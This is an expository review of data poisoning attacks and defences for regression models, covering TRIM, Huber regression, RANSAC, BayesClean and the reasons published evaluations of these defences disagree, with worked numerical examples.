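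In the four-point example, a heavy ridge penalty helps only when the weights leave the poisoned sample with too much influence, and even then it doesn't recover the correct slope. If every weight is 1 and we use a trusted sample at (1,1) to choose λ, the best λ is infinite. This brings the slope to zero and cuts the MSE on the clean samples from 14.4 to 4.7, but the predictions then don't depend on the feature. Using the same trusted sample to choose the weights instead gives the correct slope of 1. If a defence has already reduced the poisoned sample's weight below 0.14, the slope is positive but too small, and the best λ is zero.

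However, λ is a single number, while each training sample has its own weight, so a small trusted set is less likely to mislead a defender who uses it only to choose λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods could use the trusted samples in other ways, but they wanted to show how much a standard technique can achieve.

### Cross-validation on poisoned data

Without trusted data, defenders usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the training set into parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the others, and pick the λ with the lowest average error. The held-out parts also contain poisoned samples, so the chosen λ may be one that predicts those samples well.

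In the four-point example, leave-one-out cross-validation selects an infinite penalty. When the poisoned sample is held out, the fit to the clean samples predicts +10 at x = 10, where the poisoned response is −10, so shrinking the slope reduces this error, which is the largest. An infinite penalty is also best for the clean data. But if the attacker adds a second copy of (10,−10), each copy stays in the training set when the other is held out. A steep negative slope then predicts both copies well, and cross-validation selects a penalty of zero. The resulting slope is −0.869 and the MSE on the clean samples is 16.3, the worst that any penalty could give.

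Reweighting doesn't solve this if the weights are used only in the fit. Suppose the defence has given a single poisoned sample a weight of zero. The sample no longer affects the fit, but ordinary cross-validation still counts the error in predicting it, and again selects an infinite penalty. Multiplying each held-out error by the sample's weight fixes this, and cross-validation then selects a penalty of zero, which gives a slope of 1. This works only when the weights are right, because a poisoned sample that keeps its weight affects both the fit and the choice of λ.

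Individual samples can have a large effect on λ in real data as well. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, varied the weight of one sample at a time in the cross-validation error and recorded how the best λ changed. They call samples that lower λ *expanders* and samples that raise it *shrinkers*. In data on the body fat of 252 men, one strong expander, a man with very unusual measurements, reduced the best λ to zero when given three or four times the normal weight. The strongest shrinker had measurements close to the average, so a sample doesn't have to look unusual to change λ substantially. These data were not poisoned, but an attacker could presumably exploit the same effect.

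Even when errors are random, cross-validation can favour the wrong coefficients. *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) analyses ridge-penalised regression when a share ε of the responses are outliers. In the simplest case, the outlying responses are pure noise. With plenty of data, least squares then estimates every coefficient at 1 − ε times its true size, so if 30% of the responses are noise, the coefficients are 70% of their true size. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem, because 30% of the held-out responses are noise too, and the shrunken coefficients predict that mixture best.

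Vilucchio and colleagues show that Huber regression and median regression also underestimate the coefficients in this case. Correcting the underestimates requires either clean validation data or knowledge of how large the true coefficients are. Raising λ helps when poisoned samples have inflated or reversed the coefficients, but here it would make the underestimation worse.

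## What happens when poisoned samples look ordinary?

Apart from the methods that use trusted data, the defences described so far rely on poisoned samples standing out in their residuals, features, neighbours or gradients. To stay hidden, an attacker can make each poisoned sample less damaging and add more of them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built three attacks that got past common filters, including filters based on nearest neighbours and training loss. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied attacks of this kind on regression and proposed a defence called BayesClean.

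### Trading damage for stealth

The attacker in the 2026 study wants to do damage and avoid detection, but these aims conflict because a poisoned sample far from the clean data does more damage and is easier to spot. A setting, α, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between them. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, as in most earlier studies. At α = 0.3 the attack is stealthy but still fairly harmful, and at α = 0.1 stealth matters far more than damage.

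The attacker judges the risk of detection by comparing the poisoned samples' distance from the line that clean data would give with the typical residual of clean samples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues considered measuring distances between samples instead, but chose distance from the line because the leading defences reject samples with large losses or gradients.

Without a defence, the model's error rose with α, so the stealthiest attacks did the least damage. But even a fairly simple attack can get past a defence. In one synthetic example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues only capped the values of the poisoned samples. TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the samples with the smallest residuals, rejected several clean samples and none of the poisoned ones. The line it fitted was further from the correct one than the undefended model's.

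### How the 2026 tests worked

The main experiments used four real datasets. The last column gives the number of trusted samples available to DUTI, the only defence in the comparison that uses them.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training samples | Features | Trusted samples for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart Disease | Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
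| Boston Housing | House prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Appliances | Household energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear regression on all four datasets, and neural networks with two hidden layers on Loan and Heart Disease. They raised the poisoning rate from 0% to 45% in steps of about 7.5 percentage points and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Poisoned samples replaced randomly chosen clean ones, so the training set stayed the same size and the defender lost clean data as the poisoning rate rose.

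The study measures each defence by its defence gain, the percentage by which it reduces the error on clean test data:

defence gain = 100 × (undefended error − defended error) / undefended error.

A gain of 50% means the defence halved the error, and a gain of −100% means the defence doubled it. A negative gain means the defender would have done better with no defence.

The gain depends as much on the attack as on the defence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a defended model always has an MSE of 0.015. If an aggressive attack raises the undefended MSE to 0.060, the gain is 75%. If a stealthy attack raises it only to 0.012, the gain is −25%, although the defended model is as accurate as before. A negative gain under a stealthy attack can therefore mean that the defence adds more error than the attack does, even though the predictions may still be useful.

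### Where the defences helped and where they did harm

The first comparison covered TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes samples whose gradients stand out along one direction. A second comparison added DUTI and Proda, which starts from many small groups of samples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the following pattern for linear regression.

| Defence | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
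|---|---|---|
| TRIM, SEVER and Proda | Low poisoning rates, in most cases | High poisoning rates |
| Huber regression | Appliances | The other three datasets, at various degrees of stealth |
| DUTI | Most tests | Boston Housing |

Some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and did harm above that, even against the attack that ignored stealth. Most of the defences in the first comparison had a negative gain against the stealthiest attack. Without a defence, neural networks were more vulnerable than linear models, and the defences helped them less overall.

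Some of the settings put the defences at a disadvantage. TRIM, SEVER and Proda take the number of samples to reject as an input, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set this to 40% of the training set at every poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 7.5%, the defences must therefore discard at least 35% of the clean samples, and at 45% they must keep some poisoned samples. To save time, Proda was also run with groups of five samples, too few for datasets with between 13 and 88 features.

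Over-trimming could explain some of the negative gains at low poisoning rates, but not why the defences got worse as the rate rose towards 40%, since rejecting 40% of the samples was then closer to the right choice.

The linear models in the 2026 tests also had no ridge penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set λ to zero because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a value so low that it made almost no difference. Their results therefore don't show how these defences would work alongside a penalty that the defender adjusts after an attack.

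### How mild poison escapes trimming

In the four-point example, a single sample with very high leverage pulled the line toward itself, which made its own residual small. Many poisoned samples with modest leverage can do the same together, each shifting the line slightly until it is closer to them than to many clean samples.

In another synthetic example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned samples, but it still began to miss some of them at a poisoning rate of about 24%. The researchers believe this happens when the average error of the clean samples approaches or exceeds that of the poisoned ones. Carnerero Cano (2024) calls the number of poisoned samples needed to reach this point "poisonability" in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the attack and the defence.

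In the study's synthetic data, the clean features are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the responses are 0.8x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. As a simplified example, suppose that the model is a line through the origin and that all the poisoned samples are at x = 5 or x = −5, with responses 3 units closer to zero than the true line. These responses are 2.5 standard deviations of the noise from the true line, and about one clean sample in 80 is farther from it than that by chance.

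The average of x² is 25/3 for clean samples and 25 for poisoned ones, so at a poisoning rate of ε the poisoned samples' share of the fit is

s = 3ε/(1 + 2ε).

The poisoned samples alone would give a slope of 0.2, so the fitted slope is 0.8 − 0.6s. With plenty of data, the mean squared residuals in the training set are as follows.

| Poisoning rate | Fitted slope | Mean squared residual, clean samples | Mean squared residual, poisoned samples |
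|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.44 | – |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.63 | 5.06 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 1.99 | 2.94 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 2.39 | 1.72 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 2.77 | 1.00 |

The two averages are equal at a poisoning rate of about 25%. Above that rate, a defence that keeps the samples with the smallest residuals favours the poisoned ones. This rate is close to 24% only by coincidence, because it depends on where the attacker puts the poisoned samples.

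Trimming can go wrong well before the averages meet, because it ranks individual samples, and the residuals of mildly poisoned samples overlap with those of noisy clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 10%, every poisoned sample in this example has a residual of 2.25, and about 8% of the clean samples have larger residuals. If a defender drops the 10% of the training set with the largest residuals, about 70% of the dropped samples are clean.

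In some applications, attackers can construct poisoned samples that look ordinary. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies lines that predict a key's position in a sorted database. An attacker can add keys next to legitimate ones, which makes the poisoned keys hard to catch with Huber regression or RANSAC. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) found a similar problem outside regression on fixed datasets. A screen based on residuals caught aggressive poisoning but became less effective as the attack became stealthier.

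### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed BayesClean as a defence against stealthy attacks. It rejects samples whose responses are too far from a model's prediction, relative to the model's uncertainty. It doesn't need trusted data or a preset number of samples to reject. Because it either keeps or drops each sample, it is a form of trimming.

The uncertainty comes from Bayesian linear regression, which produces a probability distribution over the coefficients instead of a single best value. For a sample with features x, the model gives a predicted response and a variance around it,

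v + xᵀSx,

where v is the estimated noise variance and S is the covariance matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The square root of the total is the predictive spread. BayesClean then works in three steps:

1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the training data, estimating both v and the strength of the shrinkage from the data.
2. Compute the prediction and the predictive spread for every training sample.
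3. Keep the samples within c₁ spreads of their predictions, flag those between c₁ and c₂ spreads for inspection, and reject the rest.

If v were fixed, extra data could only narrow the spread, because S shrinks as samples accumulate. But the model learns v from the residuals. Its estimate is approximately

v = (sum of squared residuals)/(N − g),

where g measures how many coefficients the data determine well. When poisoned samples follow a different pattern from the clean ones, no single line fits both groups, so the residuals grow and v grows with them. This widens the spread around every prediction, including those for clean samples. In the study's synthetic illustration, the spread grew visibly as the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 18%.

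In the simplified calculation above, the spread grows from 1.20 with no poison to 1.48 at a poisoning rate of 20%. It then stops growing and is down to 1.44 at 40%, because the line has moved so close to the poisoned samples that they fit it well.

### What BayesClean achieved

BayesClean's gain was steadier than that of the other defences and sometimes increased with the poisoning rate. It only matched them at low rates and against aggressive attacks, but did better than most once the rate passed 20% to 30%, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection.

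Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also used BayesClean to filter training data for neural networks, although its own model is linear. It was competitive in most of those tests and most useful against stealthy attacks at high poisoning rates. Some gains were still negative, and they conclude that neural networks are harder to defend.

The BayesClean paper attributes the method's success at high poisoning rates to the predictive spread, but the thresholds may matter just as much. The experiments used c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.5 throughout and rejected the flagged samples too, so only c₁ affected the result. In a clean training set with normally distributed residuals, only about 38% of samples lie within half a spread of their predictions. BayesClean would then reject the other 62%, more than the 40% that TRIM had to reject. Although BayesClean doesn't preset how many samples to reject, its thresholds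 largely determine the number.

In the simplified calculation, BayesClean catches the poisoned samples because its threshold is narrow. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the poisoned residuals are 1.71 and the threshold of half a spread is 0.74, so BayesClean rejects every poisoned sample. It still does so at 40%, where TRIM would rank the poisoned samples ahead of many clean ones. With a threshold of 1.5 spreads, BayesClean would keep all the poisoned samples at either rate.

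Removing the poisoned samples doesn't repair the fit, however, because the clean samples that remain are the ones closest to the tilted line. At a poisoning rate of 20%, refitting to them raises the slope only from 0.54 to about 0.57, when the true value is 0.8. BayesClean fits the Bayesian model only once, so it can't restore the clean samples it has rejected.

The four-point example is just as sensitive to the threshold. The Bayesian model's shrinkage moves the slope from −0.754 to −0.564, which partly unmasks the poisoned sample. That sample is then 0.84 spreads from its prediction, while the clean ones are 0.39, 0.76 and 1.13 spreads from theirs. The table shows the ordinary least squares refit to the samples within each threshold.

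| Threshold, in spreads | Samples kept | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1,1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,1), (2,2) and (10,−10) | −0.905 |
| 1.5 | All four | −0.754 |

The published setting of 0.5 gives the correct slope, but only by discarding three of the four samples. No threshold removes the poisoned sample without also removing (3,3).

### The printed rejection rule

These calculations use the interval that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe in words, which extends equally far above and below the prediction. The formula that they print is different. With μ as the prediction and σ as the predictive spread, it accepts a response y if

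|y| ≤ |μ + c₁σ|,

whereas the symmetric interval would be |y − μ| ≤ c₁σ. The same formula appears in both the main text and the pseudocode.

The difference matters most when predictions are far from zero. Suppose the spread is 1 and c₁ is 0.5. For a prediction of 2, the symmetric interval accepts responses from 1.5 to 2.5, but the printed rule accepts anything from −2.5 to 2.5. For a prediction of −2, the printed rule accepts responses from −1.5 to 1.5, so it would reject a response equal to the prediction. Negative values are common in these experiments because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues standardised the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean samples.

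The experiments may have used the symmetric interval, in which case only the formula needs correcting. Anyone who implements BayesClean from the printed formula would get a defence that, unlike the symmetric version, treats positive and negative predictions differently.

### Untested defences and attackers

The comparison omits N-LID and BIG-LID, the two defences based on local intrinsic dimensionality, although Heart Disease and Appliances were also used to test BIG-LID. The results for TRIM and SEVER don't show how N-LID and BIG-LID would perform. The stealthy attacker keeps poisoned samples close to the regression line, but they may still lie at unusual distances from other samples, so distances might reveal some that residuals miss. However, Koh and colleagues' attacks bypassed filters including some based on nearest neighbours.

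The attacks weren't adaptive either. The attacker tries not to look like an outlier but ignores how any particular defence, such as TRIM or SEVER, chooses samples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that attacks built around a defence's exact rules are often too hard to optimise. Their negative results still hold, since an attacker who knew the defence could presumably do at least as much harm. The good results for BayesClean are weaker evidence, because an attacker who knew about it might do much better.

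BayesClean's interval is an obvious target for an attacker who wants poisoned samples to look ordinary, because its centre and width both come from the poisoned data. The noise estimate also depends on squared residuals, so a few extreme samples could widen the interval for all the others. Huber regression usually avoids this problem by estimating the scale from the median.

Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, show that Bayesian models offer no general protection. Their attacker knows the data and the model and attacks by reweighting samples. A weight of 0 deletes an observation, and a whole number above 1 adds copies. In experiments that included regression, deleting a handful of observations reversed a decision based on the model. They did not test BayesClean, and their attacker can delete clean data, which many poisoning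 attackers can't. But their method can target a single quantity that the model estimates, and BayesClean relies on two such quantities for every sample.

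## Why do published tests of these defences disagree?

Tests of TRIM, the defence that repeatedly refits a model to the samples with the smallest residuals, have produced conflicting results. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues reported that it kept the MSE within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. In 2020, Weerasinghe and colleagues compared it with their own defence, N-LID, and found that on one dataset TRIM's MSE was 31.76% higher than the undefended model's. In their 2021 tests of BIG-LID on nonlinear regression, TRIM did worse than no defence in most cases.

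### The order of the rows

In 2020, Weerasinghe and colleagues looked for the cause in the code behind the 2018 results. That code places the poisoned samples after the n clean ones, and TRIM then takes the first n rows as its starting subset. Its first fit therefore uses only the clean samples and already gives the model that TRIM is meant to recover. The published description of TRIM calls for a random starting subset instead.

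The four-point example shows how much row order can affect TRIM's result. If the rows are in the order (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (10,−10), TRIM starts from the first three and returns the correct slope of 1. A random shuffle puts the poisoned sample in the starting subset three times out of four, and in those cases TRIM settles at a slope of −0.905. Averaged over all shuffles, the MSE on the clean samples is 12.7, compared with 0 in the original order and 14.4 with no defence.

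Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM. The table shows how TRIM and two older defences changed the average MSE compared with an undefended ridge model. The first figure in each pair is for the BFlip attack and the second for IFlip, which is usually milder.

| Dataset | Features | TRIM | Huber regression | RANSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 274 | −38%, −70% | +100%, +47% | +53%, +62% |
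| OMNeT | 111 | +32%, +7% | +29%, +7% | +20%, +62% |
| Loan | 88 | −2%, −1% | +22%, +24% | +33%, +23% |
| Grid | 12 | −7%, −1% | −7%, −2% | −6%, −1% |
| Machine | 6 | −86%, −62% | −36%, −40% | −70%, −83% |

TRIM still helped in eight of the ten tests, but on House, which both studies used, it did far worse than in the 2018 study. The increases in error printed for the undefended model are probably multiples rather than percentages. If so, TRIM's error on House was about 16 times the clean model's under BFlip and 5 times under IFlip.

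Row order is the most likely reason for this gap, though nobody has isolated its effect. Comparing both orders on the same data would settle the question, but Weerasinghe and colleagues report only the shuffled runs. The running times also fit their explanation. On House, TRIM was about 16 times as fast as RANSAC in the 2018 tests but less than twice as fast in the 2020 ones. Starting at the solution would have given TRIM a larger lead in 2018, but different implementations could also explain the change.

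The front page of *manip-ml*, Jagielski's public repository for the 2018 code, has no note about row order. The closest thing to an independent replication is by Müller and colleagues, who added poisoned samples to 26 datasets, shuffled the rows and still found TRIM effective. Its success therefore doesn't depend entirely on starting with clean samples. But their attack changes only the responses, which leaves poisoned samples with large residuals, so the row-order finding still casts doubt on the claim that TRIM withstands attacks that also change the features.

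Wen and colleagues found TRIM effective against such an attack, but their study is weaker evidence. Alina Oprea, a member of the team, also helped develop TRIM, and they took three of their four datasets from the 2018 repository. They don't say whether they shuffled the rows, and they measured error on the samples the defence kept.

### Other differences between the studies

The studies also differ in almost everything else that could affect the result.

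| | Jagielski and colleagues | Müller and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Weerasinghe and colleagues, N-LID | Weerasinghe and colleagues, BIG-LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in undefended error | 60-fold on House with ridge | Twofold for most models at 4% poisoning | About threefold on House with LASSO | Printed as 25.6% on House and 0.50% on Loan, probably multiples | 7% to 29% |
| Highest poisoning rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
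| Features | About 90 to 275 | Varies over 26 datasets | 3 to 8 in the defence tests | 6 to 274 | Expanded by nonlinear functions |
| Models | Linear | Four linear, three nonlinear | Linear | Mainly linear | Nonlinear |
| TRIM's information about the poison | Exact number | Fixed guess of 14% | Exact rate | Probably the exact number | Not stated |
| Baseline for the defended error | Clean and undefended models | Clean model | Clean model | Undefended model | Clean model |

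When an attack is weak, a defence can reduce the error only slightly. On the household energy data in the 2021 tests, even a perfect defence could have lowered the error by only about 7%, compared with probably about 96% on House in 2020. Discarding clean samples can easily raise TRIM's error by more than 7%, so TRIM can be worse than no defence in one study and very useful in another.

How good a result looks depends on the baseline. Under BFlip, shuffled TRIM reduced the error on House by 38% compared with no defence, but the result looks less successful when compared with the clean model.

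An attack's strength also depends on the model. StatP, a fast attack designed by Jagielski and colleagues, puts poisoned samples at the extreme corners of the feature range. It damages linear models, but when Müller and colleagues used it to poison 10% of the data for a neural network, the MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. They explain that real samples rarely lie in those corners, so a flexible model can fit the poisoned samples without changing its predictions elsewhere. Testing a defence against StatP on a neural network therefore provides very little evidence that the defence works.

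Which attack is stronger also depends on how error is measured. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack by Wen and colleagues produced average MSEs between 1.2 and 4 times those of the 2018 attack. But their attack maximises the error on the clean and poisoned training samples together, and a poisoned sample can raise that error just by being hard to fit. For example, suppose an attacker can add a sample at (x, −10) to our three clean points, with any choice of x.

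| Choice of x | MSE on all four training samples | MSE on the three clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 28.5 | 4.7 |
| 5.4 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

The first choice gives the highest possible training error, but the second does almost four times as much damage to predictions for clean samples.

Each of the five studies also introduces its own defence, which ranks at or near the top. This needn't reflect biased reporting, since researchers know best how to set up their own method. The studies often test other defences in conditions they weren't designed for. Jagielski and colleagues wrote their own version of an earlier robust regression method and found that its error could be up to 63,087 times the error without a defence. They attribute this to the method's assumptions about the features, which their data didn't meet. DUTI is designed to suggest corrected responses for an expert to check, but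 in the 2021 tests Weerasinghe and colleagues used it only to rank samples from most to least suspicious, then trained on the least suspicious ones.

### Huber regression and RANSAC

In the 2020 results, Huber regression and RANSAC raised the error in every test on the three datasets with the most features and lowered it in every test on the other two. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise spread over many features hides the poisoned samples.

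A more specific reason for RANSAC's results is that, like Proda, it needs a random subset with little or no poison, and the subsets have to grow with the number of features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a subset of seven samples, which is enough for the Machine dataset, has a 21% chance of being entirely clean. The chance is about two in a billion for Loan, which needs 89 samples, and about 2 in 10²⁷ for House.

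Huber regression has the related problem of masking. In least squares, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. This is about 0.06 for Machine but up to 0.33 for House, so masking is a much greater risk on House. The ridge penalty reduces leverage, so these figures are upper limits.

The number of features doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Huber regression withstood the attack by Müller and colleagues on the Warfarin data, which have well over a hundred features, but in the 2026 tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues it did badly on Boston Housing, which has only 13. The evidence for good performance with few features is also weak, because the attack did little damage to Grid in the first place and Machine has only 125 training samples.

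RANSAC's results on House also conflict. In 2018 it cut the error by 92%, from 60 times the clean model's to 4.66 times, but in 2020 it raised the undefended error by more than half. Row order can't be the reason, because RANSAC draws its subsets at random, but the settings may explain the difference. Jagielski and colleagues tried five subset sizes, kept the one with the lowest MSE and accepted a model only if it left fewer outliers than there were poisoned samples, a number a real defender doesn't know. Huber regression's failure on House is more convincing, because it more than tripled the undefended error even though they gave it the best of five thresholds.

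### Tuning on clean data

Weerasinghe and colleagues assume that the defender has no samples known to be clean, but they chose the settings for each learning algorithm by cross-validation on a clean dataset. These settings include the ridge penalty λ, which ranged from 0.0002 on OMNeT to 0.0373 on House. A defender with only poisoned data would have to cross-validate on that data, where the poison can distort the choice of settings.

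Since the undefended model had the same advantage, this probably distorts the size of the errors more than the ranking of the defences, though it could still affect the ranking on individual datasets. The penalty on OMNeT was roughly a hundredth of those on the other datasets, and a very light penalty lets high-leverage samples change the fit more. This may be one reason TRIM, Huber regression and RANSAC all did worse than no defence there, although nobody has tested it.

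Müller and colleagues came closer to a real defender's position. They created 156 training sets, most of them poisoned, and tuned every model separately on each one. But they chose the stopping threshold for their defence, iTRIM, using the same 26 datasets on which they reported its results. This could have inflated the results, but the risk is small because a wide range of thresholds worked about equally well.

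### What a fair test needs

A fair test should shuffle the rows and give every defence a starting point that a real defender could obtain. It should also repeat the experiment many times, because a method like TRIM can succeed from one start and fail badly from another. Jagielski et al., Wen et al. and Weerasinghe et al. each averaged over five runs or data splits in their linear tests. If a defence fails in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five runs will include no failures. With 30 runs, the chance is about 0.1%. Published results should include the worst runs as well as the average, since a defender usually trains the model only once.

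Tests also need to repeat the attack, because a single set of poisoned samples can make a defence look much better or worse than it is. When Jagielski and colleagues computed their strongest attack from a different sample of the house data, the MSE was 0.48 times the original for ridge regression and 1.78 times the original for LASSO.

Testing a defence against attacks of several strengths shows how strong an attack must be before the defence does more good than harm. Weerasinghe and colleagues left out one published attack because it had no noticeable effect on the MSE even at a poisoning rate of 20%. Such an attack is a poor test of how well a defence removes poison, but it does show how much harm the defence does when there is little damage to prevent.

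The test also needs adaptive attacks, which aim to maximise the defended model's error. Of the five studies in the table, only the BIG-LID study includes one. After every change to the poison, an attacker targeting TRIM would have to recompute which samples TRIM keeps. That selection changes abruptly, so following gradients may not work well, and the test should also include searches that don't use them.

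Runs without an attack are informative only if the defence isn't configured for clean data. In the 2020 tests, every defence performed about as well as the undefended model when there was no poison. But if TRIM's number of poisoned samples is set to zero, it keeps every sample and is identical to the undefended model. Müller and colleagues used a fixed guess of 14%, which makes the test informative because TRIM then has to discard clean samples.

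Any clean data a defence uses, even just to choose its settings, should count as one of its requirements. Tests should give the other defences the same clean samples and also include a model trained on those samples alone. If that model does just as well, the defence has gained nothing from the rest of the training set.

Finally, a study should report the MSE of the clean, undefended and defended models together. Readers can then work out how much damage the attack did and how much of it remains after the defence, whereas a single percentage omits one or the other. They can also see when the attack was too weak for the comparison to mean much.
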